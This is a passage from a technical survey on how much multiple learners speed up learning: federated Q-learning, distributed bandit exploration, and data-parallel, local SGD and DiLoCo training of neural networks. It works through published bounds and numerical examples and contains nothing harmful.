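### Which errors shrink with more agents

In *Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues (2022) proved a linear speedup for this cycle under realistic sampling, where an agent's samples are correlated because each state depends on the one before. Earlier proofs had assumed either independent samples or communication after every update.

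After T updates per agent, the expected squared error of the averaged table is, up to constants, at most the sum of three terms. The number c is slightly below 1, and τ grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

| Source of error | Size | Falls with N? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting table | cᵀ/α | No |
| Sampling noise | α · τ²/N | Yes, as 1/N |
| Drift between averages | (K − 1) · α² · τ | No |

Less noise saves time only because it lets the agents take larger steps, which correct the starting table sooner. Suppose the target is a squared error of 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a lone learner needs a step size of 0.001 and about 1,000 updates. Ten agents can use a step size of 0.01 and make 100 updates each.

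Larger steps also let the agents' tables drift further apart between averages. This drift grows with the square of the step size, so the ten agents have to average after every 10 updates, for a total of 10 rounds. In general, Khodadadian and colleagues' schedule needs about as many rounds as there are agents. The step size cannot exceed 1, so in this example the speedup stops growing at around 1,000 agents.

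### How many agents it takes to beat one

The factor 1/N is only useful if the rest of the formula is close to what a lone learner needs. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, compared the 2022 guarantee with the best one for ordinary single-agent Q-learning. They found that the federated guarantee is better only if the number of agents exceeds about

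|S|⁶ · |A|⁴/(1 − γ)⁵

for |S| states and |A| actions. With 20 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.9, that is 4 × 10¹⁵ agents. Like DistMT-LSVI's, the guarantee is too loose to promise a gain to any real group.

Woo and colleagues' sharper analysis reduces the threshold to about 1/(1 − γ), or ten agents in this example, when all agents explore in the same way. They also showed that each agent need not visit every state and action, as long as the group covers them all. For example, an agent that sees only the left half of a maze and another that sees only the right half can complete the table together, though neither could alone.

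Plain averaging wastes some of this benefit. Suppose one agent has moved an entry from 0 to 8 and nine others have never visited it. The average is 0.8, so most of the progress is lost. Woo and colleagues give more weight to agents that updated an entry more often. With this change, the guarantee is as good as if one learner had processed all the data, however differently the agents explore.

### The least communication that gives any speedup

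Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, proved that if the agents average their tables fewer than about 1/(1 − γ) times, up to logarithmic factors, then on some problems their error falls no faster than a single learner's, however many agents there are.

The cause is the maximum in the update rule. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum is 0.5 on average instead of 0. If a hundred agents each take the maximum and then average their results, they get about 0.5. If they average their estimates first and then take the maximum, they get about 0.06. Agents that update on their own for a long time keep taking maxima over noisy tables, and averaging later cannot remove the bias.

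When the agents only evaluate a fixed policy, the update contains no maximum over actions, and a single round of communication at the end is enough for a linear speedup.

Salgia and Chi's own algorithm, Fed-DVR-Q, meets the lower bound up to logarithms. Its agents do not make many small updates on separate tables. Each one evaluates a large batch of samples against the same shared table, and the server averages the results into one big update. The samples per agent are proportional to

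|S| · |A|/(N · (1 − γ)³ · ε²)

where ε is the largest error allowed in any entry. For one agent, this matches the best possible rate, so the speedup does not depend on a weak lone learner. The guaranteed number of rounds still contains a large constant. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.03, it is about 1,340 at best, against the 10 that 1/(1 − γ) suggests.

In a simulation with three states and two actions, Salgia and Chi increased the group from 5 to 25 agents. The samples per agent fell in inverse proportion to the number of agents, and the communication per agent stayed the same.

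### Average reward and a fixed number of rounds

For a machine that runs indefinitely, average reward per step may be a better goal than a discounted total. Jiao, Woo and colleagues gave the first federated Q-learning algorithm for this goal in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (January 2026). The number of rounds it needs again does not depend on the number of agents.

Their agents use ordinary discounted Q-learning but raise the discount factor towards 1 in stages. In one version, stage k has a discount factor of k/(k + 1) and ends with a single round of averaging. During a stage, every agent takes its maxima from the last averaged table, which keeps the bias described above small. The error after k stages is about h/k, where h measures how much the starting state matters to an agent that acts optimally, so the group needs about h/ε stages, and the same number of averaging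 rounds, to reach an error of ε.

In stage k, each agent samples every state and action about k²/N times. Added up over all stages, this comes to about

(h/ε)³/(3N)

sweeps through the table. If h = 10 and ε = 0.1, a lone learner needs about 333,000 sweeps and 100 agents need about 3,300 each, with 100 rounds in both cases. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Even the longest stage has only 10,000 sweeps to share out, so more than about 10,000 agents would bring no further gain.

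A fixed number of rounds also limits the speedup in elapsed time. If a sweep takes 0.1 seconds and a round takes one second, a lone learner finishes in about 9 hours. A group needs at least 100 seconds to communicate, so it can be at most about 333 times as fast. With 100 agents, the speedup is about 77.

The result is less impressive when compared with a better single learner, as it was for DistMT-LSVI. Jiao and colleagues' comparison includes a more elaborate single-agent method that finds a good policy in about (h/ε)² sweeps. Their federated algorithm needs (h/ε)⁵/N sweeps to do the same, so in this example its guarantee is better only with more than a million agents. They chose plain Q-learning because it is simple and widely used, and they acknowledge that its rate is not the best possible.

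### When the environments differ

All these proofs assume that the agents face the same environment, but robots in different homes do not.

Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2026) analyzed that case in *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*. SARSA resembles Q-learning, but its update uses the action the agent takes next, not the best one in the table. It therefore estimates the value of the policy in use, and the group improves that policy after each round. The agents share a list of weights on known features instead of a table.

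The group converges to one compromise set of weights. Its expected squared distance from the compromise is at most about

starting error + α·τ/N + α²·τ² + α²·(K − 1)²·D²

where K is again the number of updates between rounds, τ is now the time an environment takes to forget where the agent started, and D grows with the differences between environments. The formula leaves out constants and a term that disappears if every round starts from typical states. Only α·τ/N, the noise, falls with the number of agents. The term with D disappears if the agents average after every update, and it shrinks as the steps get smaller. It is also zero if the environments differ only in their rewards.

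The group can thus get arbitrarily close to the compromise. But the compromise differs from what would be best for each agent, by an amount that can grow with the differences in the agents' transitions and rewards. Adding agents, samples or rounds does not reduce this gap.

A simple model shows the effect on speedup. Let b be the distance between the compromise and one agent's own best solution, and let σ²/m be the squared error from noise after m samples. A lone learner has no bias, so its squared error is σ²/m. In a group of N, it is b² + σ²/(N·m). Solving both for a target error ε and dividing gives

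speedup = N · (1 − b²/ε²)

The table uses b = 0.1 and σ² = 100.

| Target error ε | Samples for a lone learner | Samples per agent, 10 agents | Speedup, 10 agents | Speedup, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 42 | 9.6 | 96 |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 333 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 0.15 | 4,444 | 800 | 5.6 | 56 |
| 0.11 | 8,264 | 4,762 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 0.1 or less | 10,000 or more | never | none | none |

The speedup is nearly linear as long as the target error is several times the bias, but it falls sharply as the target approaches the bias. Neither ten nor a hundred agents can get the error below 0.1, though a lone learner can by collecting more samples.

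When error is measured from the compromise, aiming for a smaller error has the opposite effect and lets more agents help. Mangold and colleagues show that the number of samples each agent needs is proportional to the largest of a constant, 1/(N·ε²) and 1/ε, where N is the number of agents and ε is the target error. Ignoring constants, extra agents stop helping at about N = 1/ε, which is 10 agents for an error of 0.1 and 100 for an error of 0.01. Large groups are therefore most useful when the target error is small but still well above the bias.

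In their experiments, half the agents had one small random environment and half had another. Larger groups, up to 100 agents, reached higher precision. The drift caused by the different environments spoiled the result only when agents made 10,000 updates between communication rounds. Neural networks that are averaged too rarely drift apart in a similar way.

### Reward lost while learning

The results so far are about how many samples it takes to get a good enough estimate. If the agents are already at work, the reward they lose while learning may matter more. Regret is this loss, measured as the difference between what the best policy would earn and what the agents' policies earn, added up over all episodes.

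Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026), in *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, published in September, bound the regret of an algorithm called Fed-LSVI. It uses the same kind of model as DistMT-LSVI, with d known features and episodes of H steps, but all N agents learn one task. If each plays T episodes, their total regret is at most about √(N·d³H⁴·T). Regret per agent is then

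√(d³H⁴ · T/N)

so it falls only as the square root of the number of agents. A hundred agents that each play as many episodes as a lone learner lose a tenth as much reward each.

This may look like a much weaker speedup than 1/N, but it describes the same gain after a fixed number of episodes. To get a speedup, fix the average loss per episode instead. Dividing the regret per agent by T gives √(d³H⁴/(N·T)). Setting this equal to ε and solving for T gives

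T = d³H⁴/(N · ε²)

The number of episodes each agent needs falls as 1/N. With d = H = 10 and an average loss of 1, out of a maximum reward of 10, a lone learner needs about 10 million episodes and a hundred agents need about 100,000 each. Liang and colleagues' full bound has another term that requires at least about d²H²/ε episodes per agent. That is 10,000 in this example, so the speedup cannot exceed about 1,000.

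Between rounds, all the agents follow the same policy, which favours actions that the group has rarely tried. An agent calls for a round when its new data would change the shared estimates enough. The agents then send summaries of their data, and the server updates the estimates one step at a time, from the last step of the episode to the first, because the value of each step depends on the value of the next. One round therefore takes H exchanges, one for each step of the episode.

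The number of rounds grows with the number of agents, but only logarithmically with T. For a hundred agents and 100,000 episodes, the theorem allows about 4,000 rounds. Each agent would upload about 4.4 million numbers, roughly the size of its raw record at four numbers per step. The summaries reduce traffic only in longer runs or when each state takes many numbers to describe.

Fed-LSVI has a bias too. If each agent's environment departs from the shared model by up to ξ, the bound on each agent's regret grows by about ξ·d·H² per episode, however many agents there are. To keep the original guarantee, ξ must be no larger than about √(d/(N·T)), which is 0.001 in the example and shrinks as the number of agents grows.

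### Sharing one part and keeping another

Robots in different homes might describe their surroundings in the same way but attach different values to what they see. For agents that evaluate a fixed policy, Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation*, split each agent's estimate into a shared part and an individual part.

An agent's weights are the product of a shared matrix B and a short personal list ω. With 100 features and 5 shared dimensions, B has 500 entries and ω has 5. After a few steps in its own environment, each agent updates ω and proposes a change to B. The server averages only the proposed changes to B. SKILL and L2D2-C also combine a common part with personal ones, but they freeze the common part from the start, whereas here the agents learn it together.

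Wang and colleagues assume that the agents' ideal weights have such a common structure. They prove that the squared error falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√(N·m), where m is the number of samples per agent. To reach a given error, each agent therefore needs 1/N as many samples, and the other environments leave no bias. But this holds only if the number of rounds is large compared with the number of agents. Ignoring constants, a million rounds are enough for about 70 agents.

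The rate is also slow. In Khodadadian and colleagues' analysis of discounted rewards, a lone learner evaluating a fixed policy has a squared error proportional to 1/m. If a lone learner can achieve the same rate here, its guarantee is at least as good as the group's, because each agent collects at least as many samples as there are agents. The theorem therefore shows that a larger group using this method beats a smaller one, but not that sharing beats learning alone.

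The experiments do suggest a benefit. Six agents estimated values for Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, with different link lengths. For most agents, one model averaged over the group settled on the wrong values, while the personalised version learned faster than a lone agent and reached the right ones. In a harder test, the agents also had to learn policies, and half had mirrored controls, so the right action for one half was wrong for the other. The personalised agents started slightly behind lone learners but overtook them in most cases. Wang, Yang and Su used only three random seeds and give no speedup figure.

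Two months later, *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2026) extended the proof to agents that each learn their own policy. The error again falls as the number of agents grows, but the proof guarantees only that each policy settles where small changes no longer improve it, which may not be the best policy. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose controls differed between agents, the personalised policies did better than both separately trained policies and a single averaged policy. Agents that reused the finished shared part and trained only a new personal part adapted faster.

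## Learners that may communicate only a few times: distributed bandits

In some versions of federated Q-learning, every agent samples every state and action equally often, and the number of communication rounds need not grow with the number of agents. Most learners explore more selectively, trying several options, dropping those that work badly and focusing on those that look promising. This is harder to divide because each step depends on earlier results, including those of the other learners.

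The bandit problem is the simplest setting in which researchers have proved how much limited communication reduces the speedup. A learner has m options, each of which gives a random reward between 0 and 1 when tried, and must find the one with the highest average reward. Researchers call the learners players and write k for their number. They measure speedup in trials per player, not in hours.

It takes about 1/Δ² trials to tell that an option trails the best one by Δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a lone player therefore needs

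H = sum of 1/Δ² over all options except the best

trials in total. Suppose 98 of 100 options trail by 0.5 and one trails by 0.01. H is then 98 × 4 + 10,000 = 10,392, and nearly all of it comes from a single option.

### A vote at the end

This example also shows why the players cannot just divide the options. Whoever gets the two best still needs about 10,000 trials to tell them apart. Having every player solve the whole problem and then taking a majority vote doesn't help either, because each player must be right reasonably often, which already takes about H trials.

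Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, combined the two ideas in a method with a single exchange of messages:

1. Each player picks 6m/√k of the options at random.
2. It uses half its trials to find the best option in its own set.
3. It spends the other half testing that option again.
4. It broadcasts the option's name and its average reward in the second test.
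5. The group keeps every option with more than √k votes, pools the averages and chooses the highest.

A smaller set is easier to search because it contains, on average, only 6/√k of the difficulty H. But a player's set includes the overall best option only with probability 6/√k. Allowing for unlucky sets and failed searches, Hillel and colleagues show that each player names the best option with probability at least 2/√k. The best option therefore gets at least 2√k votes on average, enough to pass the threshold, and the second tests by the players who named it combine into a precise estimate.

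Each player needs about H/√k trials, so the speedup is of order √k, or about ten for 100 players. But the proven bound includes a factor of 24 that the bound for a lone player does not, so it guarantees a speedup only for more than 24² = 576 players. Hillel and colleagues did not try to make this constant small.

### Why a single exchange cannot do much better

Hillel and colleagues also proved that no method with one exchange at the end can beat a speedup of √k on every problem, up to logarithms. Their hard case has two good options hidden among useless ones. With 10,000 options, the good ones give average rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, and the rest always give nothing. A lone player needs on the order of 10,000 trials to find the two good options and about as many more to compare them.

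If 100 players get 100 trials each, each has about a 1% chance of ever trying the best option. On average, one player finds it and can test it at most 100 times, far short of the 10,000 tests required. With k players, m options and b trials per player, about k·b/m players find the best option and test it up to b times each. Their total, k·b²/m, has to reach about m, so b must be at least about m/√k, which is 1,000 trials each for 100 players.

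If the players could also share results halfway through, they could divide up the options, report the two good ones, and then all test those two. Each player would then need only a few hundred trials, which is close to a hundredfold speedup. Without that exchange, about 80 of the 100 players spend all their trials on useless options, because they don't know that someone else has found a better one.

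The loss comes entirely from options that are easy to rule out. If all the wrong options were worse than the best by the same small amount, the players would have to test every option thoroughly, so they could spread their trials evenly, pool the results once and get nearly the full speedup.

### Eliminating options round by round

Hillel and colleagues' other method uses many exchanges to find an option within ε of the best, and reaches a speedup of order k. In round r, every player tests all the remaining options equally often, enough times for the group's combined average for each option to be accurate to about half of 2⁻ʳ. The players then broadcast and pool their averages, and drop every option whose pooled average is more than 2⁻ʳ below the highest.

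Each round halves the tolerance, so each remaining option needs about four times as many trials as in the round before. The k players split these trials equally, so each needs about 1/k as many as a lone player would. The method takes at most 1 + ⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ rounds, or eight for ε = 0.01, regardless of the number of players.

If the group can communicate in only R rounds, it can shrink the tolerance in larger steps, for a speedup of about ε^(2/R)·k. This speedup is poor when R is small, so with 100 players and ε = 0.01, four rounds give a speedup of about ten, no better than the single vote. Hillel and colleagues left open whether a few more rounds could give a speedup greater than √k that doesn't depend on ε.

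### What a few more exchanges add

Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, showed that they can, provided the players know in advance how much time they have. With c exchanges, the speedup is about

k^(c/(c + 1))

up to logarithms. Their method shortens the list of options by the same factor at every stage. It rests on a simple count: at most H/t options can be so close to the best that ruling them out takes more than t trials, because each of them adds more than t to H.

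Take 100 players, 100 options and four stages, with about T = H/32 trials per player in each stage.

| Stage | Options at the start | Players per option | Trials per option | Options left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | T | 32 |
| 2 | 32 | 3 | 3T | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10T | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 32T = H | 1 |

If there are more options than players, each player first takes a random share of the options and narrows it down to one without communicating. Four stages would normally need four exchanges, but Tao and colleagues avoid one by starting with a vote much like Hillel and colleagues'. Three exchanges therefore give a speedup of about 32.

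The next table compares the two methods for 100 players. The last column comes from Tao and colleagues' formula, on the assumption that each exchange takes 1% of the time a lone player needs to solve the problem.

| Exchanges | Speedup in trials, Tao and colleagues | Speedup in trials, elimination with ε = 0.01 | Speedup in elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | below 1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 1 | 15.1 |
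| 3 | 31.6 | 4.6 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 39.8 | 10 | 15.4 |
| 9 | 63.1 | 36 | 9.4 |

The second exchange more than doubles the speedup measured in trials, and later exchanges add less. Measured in elapsed time, three exchanges are best here, and nine are hardly better than one.

These figures show only how the speedup scales. The speedup proven for a group of this size is much smaller, because the bound also divides by the fourth power of a logarithm, which is about 115,000 with 100 options and 10,000 trials.

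### How many rounds a nearly full speedup needs

Tao and colleagues also proved that, if the time limit is fixed and not too short, any method for k players needs at least about ln k/ln ln k rounds of communication to come within logarithmic factors of a speedup of k. Their own method uses about ln k rounds. Ignoring constants, the lower bound grows from 3 to about 5 as k grows from 100 to a million.

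Their hard problems contain options at many levels of difficulty to rule out. A small version has 100 options, of which 90 trail the best by 0.1 in average reward and nine trail it by about 0.03. Each of the 90 takes about 100 trials to rule out, and each of the last ten, including the best, needs about 1,000 trials. A single learner therefore needs about 19,000 trials in total.

Suppose 100 players fix their plans before each round. With one exchange, they don't know which ten options need the most trials, so they have to test each of the 100 options 1,000 times. Each player runs 1,000 trials, for a speedup of 19. With two exchanges, they test every option 100 times, drop 90 of them, and give the remaining ten another 900 trials each. Each player then runs 190 trials, for a speedup of 100. Each further level of difficulty requires another exchange.

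A player can also change its plan between exchanges as its own results come in. Tao and colleagues show that this helps little on their hard problems when there are fewer options than players, because no player has enough trials to learn much alone. It helps a lot when there are many more options than players, as in the opening stage of their method.

The players may instead know only what chance of error is acceptable and want to stop as soon as they reach it. Tao and colleagues prove that a nearly full speedup then requires the number of rounds to grow almost in proportion to ln(1/Δ), where Δ is the gap between the two best options. Hillel and colleagues' elimination method comes close to this minimum.

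Here the group needs rounds of communication to find out how hard its problem is. If the gap is 0.1, a lone player needs about 100 trials, so 100 players should finish after about one trial each. If the gap is 0.01, the 100 players need about 100 trials each. A group that plans for the hard case and shares nothing until the end therefore takes as long on the easy problem as a lone player would. To be fast on both, the group has to pool its results early and continue only if they are unclear.

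Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, support this explanation. They study learners that see their results only in batches, such as doctors who wait months for a treatment's outcome, and prove a lower bound on the number of batches for each problem. The bound grows roughly with the logarithm of the ratio between the problem's difficulty and that of the easiest problem the method must also solve efficiently. If the learner knows the difficulty beforehand, their algorithm needs at most five batches.

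### Messages and measured speedups

Besides counting rounds, one can count the numbers that players send, as Karpov and Zhang (2022) do in *Communication-Efficient Collaborative Best Arm Identification*. When all players face the same rewards, they can get a nearly full speedup by exchanging about k numbers in total, up to logarithmic factors, however many options there are. They do this by dropping options from their own shares without reporting which ones.

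Yahya and Maghsudi (2026), in *Distributed Linear Bandits for Freshness-Aware Preprocessing in MEC-Enabled Digital Twin Networks*, measured the speedup in a simulation of servers that choose how to divide processor time among different kinds of task. One server needed about 7,323 time slots to find the best division, and two, four and eight servers needed 3,746, 1,943 and 1,052. The speedups are 1.95, 3.8 and 7.0, so the efficiency, or speedup per server, falls from 0.98 with two servers to 0.87 with eight.

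The servers communicate only when their new data would noticeably reduce the group's uncertainty. *Service Placement in Small Cell Networks Using Distributed Best Arm Identification* shows that, under this rule, total communication grows at most in proportion to the number of servers times the square root of the total number of trials, up to logarithmic factors. The options are related, so a trial of one gives information about others. Yahya and Maghsudi assume that all servers have the same capacity and the same average workload. If the servers differed, each would have to learn alone.

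### Players with different rewards

Sometimes the players need a joint answer although their rewards differ. For example, phones in different places may have to agree on the radio channel that works best on average. Karpov and Zhang (2022), in *Parallel Best Arm Identification in Heterogeneous Environments*, proved that with R rounds, the time needed is about

H · m^(1/R)/k

and that no method can do much better. The speedup is then about k/m^(1/R). With 100 players and 10,000 options, four rounds give a speedup of about 10 and eight rounds about 32. With identical rewards, three exchanges give about 32 for any number of options.

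A player can no longer rule out an option from its own trials alone, since an option that does badly for one player may do well for the others. Karpov and Zhang build their hard case from two players, Alice and Bob. Each option's average reward depends on a string of yes-or-no features, and the early features count most. Alice's trials reveal the odd-numbered features and Bob's reveal the even-numbered ones. Alice can quickly drop every option without the first feature, but unless she tells Bob which ones those are, he wastes most of his trials on them. Once he has checked the remaining options' second feature, Alice needs his results before she can usefully check the third.

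Players also have to communicate more when their rewards differ. Karpov and Zhang show that the group needs at least about k·m bits, the number of players times the number of options, just to find the right answer, even if it gains no speed. For 100 players and 10,000 options, that is on the order of a million bits. Groups in which many players share the same problem can send much less. In the method of Yash and colleagues, most of these players only have to name one of a few candidate options, which takes three bits if there are six candidates.

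In other problems, each player looks for its own best option, but which option is best depends on every player's rewards. In *Near-Optimal Collaborative Learning in Bandits*, Réda, Vakili and Kaufmann (2022) study players whose best option is the one with the highest weighted sum of all players' rewards. Such a player often cannot find its best option alone, however many trials it has, so T(1) may not exist.

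### Problems with several steps

A bandit player can try any option at any time, but an agent in a maze can test the tenth step only after it has found the first nine. In *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026) studied agents that explore such an environment together. In each round, every agent plays one episode, whose length in steps is now called H. The agents try to learn how the environment behaves so that they can later plan for any reward.

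Barnea and colleagues prove that H rounds are enough with a number of agents that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In each round, the agents use what they know about the earlier steps to reach the next one and explore it. With ρ < H rounds, any method needs at least about A^(H/ρ)/ρ agents, where A is the number of actions.

For example, suppose only one action at each step of a maze leads onwards. With fewer rounds than steps, the group has to discover several steps per round, which it can do only by trying every combination of actions. With four actions and 30 steps, the bound is about 10¹⁸ agents for one round, 350,000 for three rounds and six for ten rounds.

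Making up for fewer rounds therefore takes a very large number of extra agents. The chains of mazes in the MOSAIC experiments limited the speedup for a similar reason, since each handover had to wait for the one before. The method with H rounds also needs many agents for its guarantee to hold. With ten states, ten steps, two actions and an error of 1 in the total reward, it needs about 2 × 10¹², before constants and logarithms.

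## Training one neural network on many machines

Bandit players can pool a few averages, and federated Q-learners can pool a table of values. Machines that train one large neural network together have to combine billions of weights, either after every step or only occasionally.

The first option is data-parallel training. Each of n machines holds an identical copy of the network, and the machines repeat a short cycle:

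1. Each machine takes its own share of a batch of training examples and computes the gradient that would lower the loss, a measure of the network's errors.
2. The machines average their gradients.
3. Every machine makes the same change to its weights, so the copies stay identical.

The average of the machines' gradients equals the gradient that one machine would have computed from the whole batch. Splitting the batch therefore doesn't change what the network learns, and the speedup depends on how much a step improves when it uses more examples.

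### Hinton's argument about identical copies

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considers this kind of pooling a basic advantage of digital computers over brains. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he writes that thousands of identical digital agents can study different data and share what they learn "very efficiently by averaging their weight changes". In analog hardware, knowledge is lost when the machine fails. A newer machine can acquire it only by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. He says averaging weight changes is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

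The argument depends on the copies being exact, just as SKILL and L2D2-C require identical backbones. It also concerns how much data the copies can process. A thousand copies process a thousand times as much text in an hour as one copy, but they learn a thousand times faster only if each copy's changes add something to the others'. Copies that start from the same weights and process enough data compute almost the same gradient, so most of them contribute very little.

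### How many examples one step can use

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when this happens. Let g be the length of the true gradient, v the variance of the gradient from a single example, h the curvature of the loss and B the batch size. If the curvature is the same in every direction, a step of size ε lowers the loss on average by

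ε·g² − ½·h·ε²·(g² + v/B)

The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction. The second is the loss from overshooting, which gets worse when the gradient is noisy. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

(g²/2h)/(1 + B_c/B), where B_c = v/g²

B_c is the critical batch size. A step with B_c examples makes half as much progress as a step with a perfect gradient. Averaged over a whole run, the number of steps is

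S = S_min · (1 + B_c/B)

where S_min is the number needed with perfect gradients. The run uses B examples in each step, so the total number of examples is

E = E_min · (1 + B/B_c), where E_min = B_c · S_min

Suppose B_c is 10,000 and each machine handles 100 examples per step. If exchanging gradients takes no time, the speedup is 101/(1 + 100/n).

| Machines | Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of S_min | Speedup | Efficiency | Examples, as a multiple of E_min |
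|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 11 | 9.2 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2 | 50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.1 | 92 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 101 |

The speedup can never exceed 101. Going from 100 machines to 1,000 less than doubles the speed and requires 5.5 times as many examples. The formula is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 1/101. The serial part is the S_min steps, which the machines can't divide among themselves because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

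McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples for a standard set of photographs to millions for agents that play the video game Dota 2. It also grew during training, because the true gradient shrinks as a network improves while the noise in estimates of it remains.

### Newer measurements of the ceiling

Later researchers kept the idea of a critical batch size but stopped trusting the formula for it. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

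Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit directly. They took saved versions of two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and trained each version for another 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at several batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss that smaller batches reached. For both models, it was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. Estimates from the gradient noise were too low by several orders of magnitude.

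A group can therefore use only a few machines efficiently early in training, but many later. When Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch twice during a run, the smaller model needed 43% fewer steps and ended with a slightly lower loss. That is a speedup of about 1.75 in steps, with a final batch four times the original size.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points to another flaw in the 2018 model. In that model, smaller batches always use examples more efficiently, so the best batch is a single example. With AdamW, however, the best batch grows with the amount of training data. Schaipp fitted a law to hundreds of training runs and found that, for D tokens in total, the best batch is about 0.67 · D^0.57 tokens, whatever the size of the network. By this law, a run with ten times the data should use a batch about 3.7 times as large and take about 2.7 times as many steps.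 More data thus lets a run use more machines, but the run still takes longer. The exact batch size matters little, since batches within a fourfold range waste at most about 5% of the computation.

The limit also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with two optimizers that treat each layer's weights as a whole matrix. On models of up to 72 billion parameters, AdamW got worse as batches grew, while SOAP and Muon stayed stable at up to 100 million tokens per batch. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon scored 62.2 on coding tests with the standard batch of 25 million tokens and 61.9 with a batch three times as large. Its mathematics score fell from 82.5 to 81.5. The larger batch cut the number of steps by almost two thirds, so this model trained nearly three times faster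 with only slightly lower scores.

*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that measures the time to reach a fixed loss. GPT-2 small was trained on 2.49 billion tokens, in batches of half a million, one million or two million. With AdamW, the larger batches never reached the loss of the smallest one, so their speedup is undefined. With a variant of SOAP, the time to reach that same loss fell from 24.9 minutes with the smallest batch to 13.8 and 8.2 minutes with the larger ones. Those are speedups of 1.8 on twice as many machines and 3.0 on four times as many, assuming that a step takes equally long however many machines share it.

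### Averaging only once in a while

That assumption fails when the machines have a slow connection, because they exchange a number for every weight at every step. In local SGD, each machine trains its own copy of the network for H steps, then the machines average their weights and continue from the average. In the extreme case, which Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright analysed in 2012, the machines average only once, at the end.

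The number of steps between averages, H, can't be arbitrarily large, because the copies drift apart in the meantime. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that on convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, local SGD needs about as many examples in total as data-parallel training. The speedup is therefore linear, even though the machines can communicate up to √T times less often in a run of T steps, or up to a thousand times less often in a run of a million.

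Later proofs show how the number of rounds depends on the problem. Take ten machines and a million steps, and ignore constants:

- On strongly convex problems, whose valley curves upwards everywhere, with machines that draw on the same data, about as many rounds as machines are enough, according to *Local SGD With a Communication Overhead Depending Only on the Number* (2020). That is ten rounds.
- If the machines' data differ, *The Role of Local Steps in Local SGD* (2022) gives about √(n·T) rounds for strongly convex problems, or about 3,200.
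- For other problems with differing data, including ones with many valleys, the same work gives (n·T)^(3/4) rounds, or about 178,000. The machines then have to average every five or six steps.

The loss of a neural network has many valleys, so the last case is the closest to practice when the machines' data differ. In all three cases, as with federated Q-learning, the speedup is linear only in runs long enough for noise to be the main source of error.

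### DiLoCo: inner steps and outer steps

Developers of language models mostly use a version of local SGD called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which dates from 2023. Each copy can itself run on thousands of chips in one data centre, which train it data-parallel over fast local connections. Only the copies exchange weights over the slower links between sites:

1. All M copies start from the same global weights.
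2. Each copy takes H inner steps on its own data, usually with AdamW.
3. Each copy computes the difference between the global weights and its own, and the group averages these differences.
4. An outer optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and takes one outer step from the old global weights. It has momentum, so it also keeps moving in the direction of earlier outer steps.
5. The copies receive the new global weights and continue, each keeping its own AdamW statistics.

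The outer step distinguishes DiLoCo from plain averaging. It also means the proofs above don't cover DiLoCo, since the average difference is generally not the gradient of any function.

### The two methods in bytes

Suppose eight data centres train a network with 10 billion weights and store each number in 2 bytes. A full set of gradients, or of weight differences, is then 20 gigabytes. The sites usually average these by passing pieces around a ring, which requires each of M sites to send 2(M − 1)/M times the full set. With eight sites, each sends 35 gigabytes per exchange.

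If each step takes 0.8 seconds of computation, a copy of the network computes for 80 seconds over 100 steps. If a copy can't compute while it communicates, and all its work is useful to the group, the speedup of eight sites over one is eight times the share of time that each copy spends computing.

| What each site sends | Data per 100 steps | Speedup at 10 gigabits per second | Speedup at 400 gigabits per second |
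|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, every step | 3,500 gigabytes | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| Weight differences, every 100 steps | 35 gigabytes | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| The same, in 4 bits per number | 8.75 gigabytes | 7.4 | 8.0 |

On the slow link, eight sites that exchange gradients at every step take more than four times as long as one site working alone. If they exchange only rarely, they are close to six times faster than the single site, or more.

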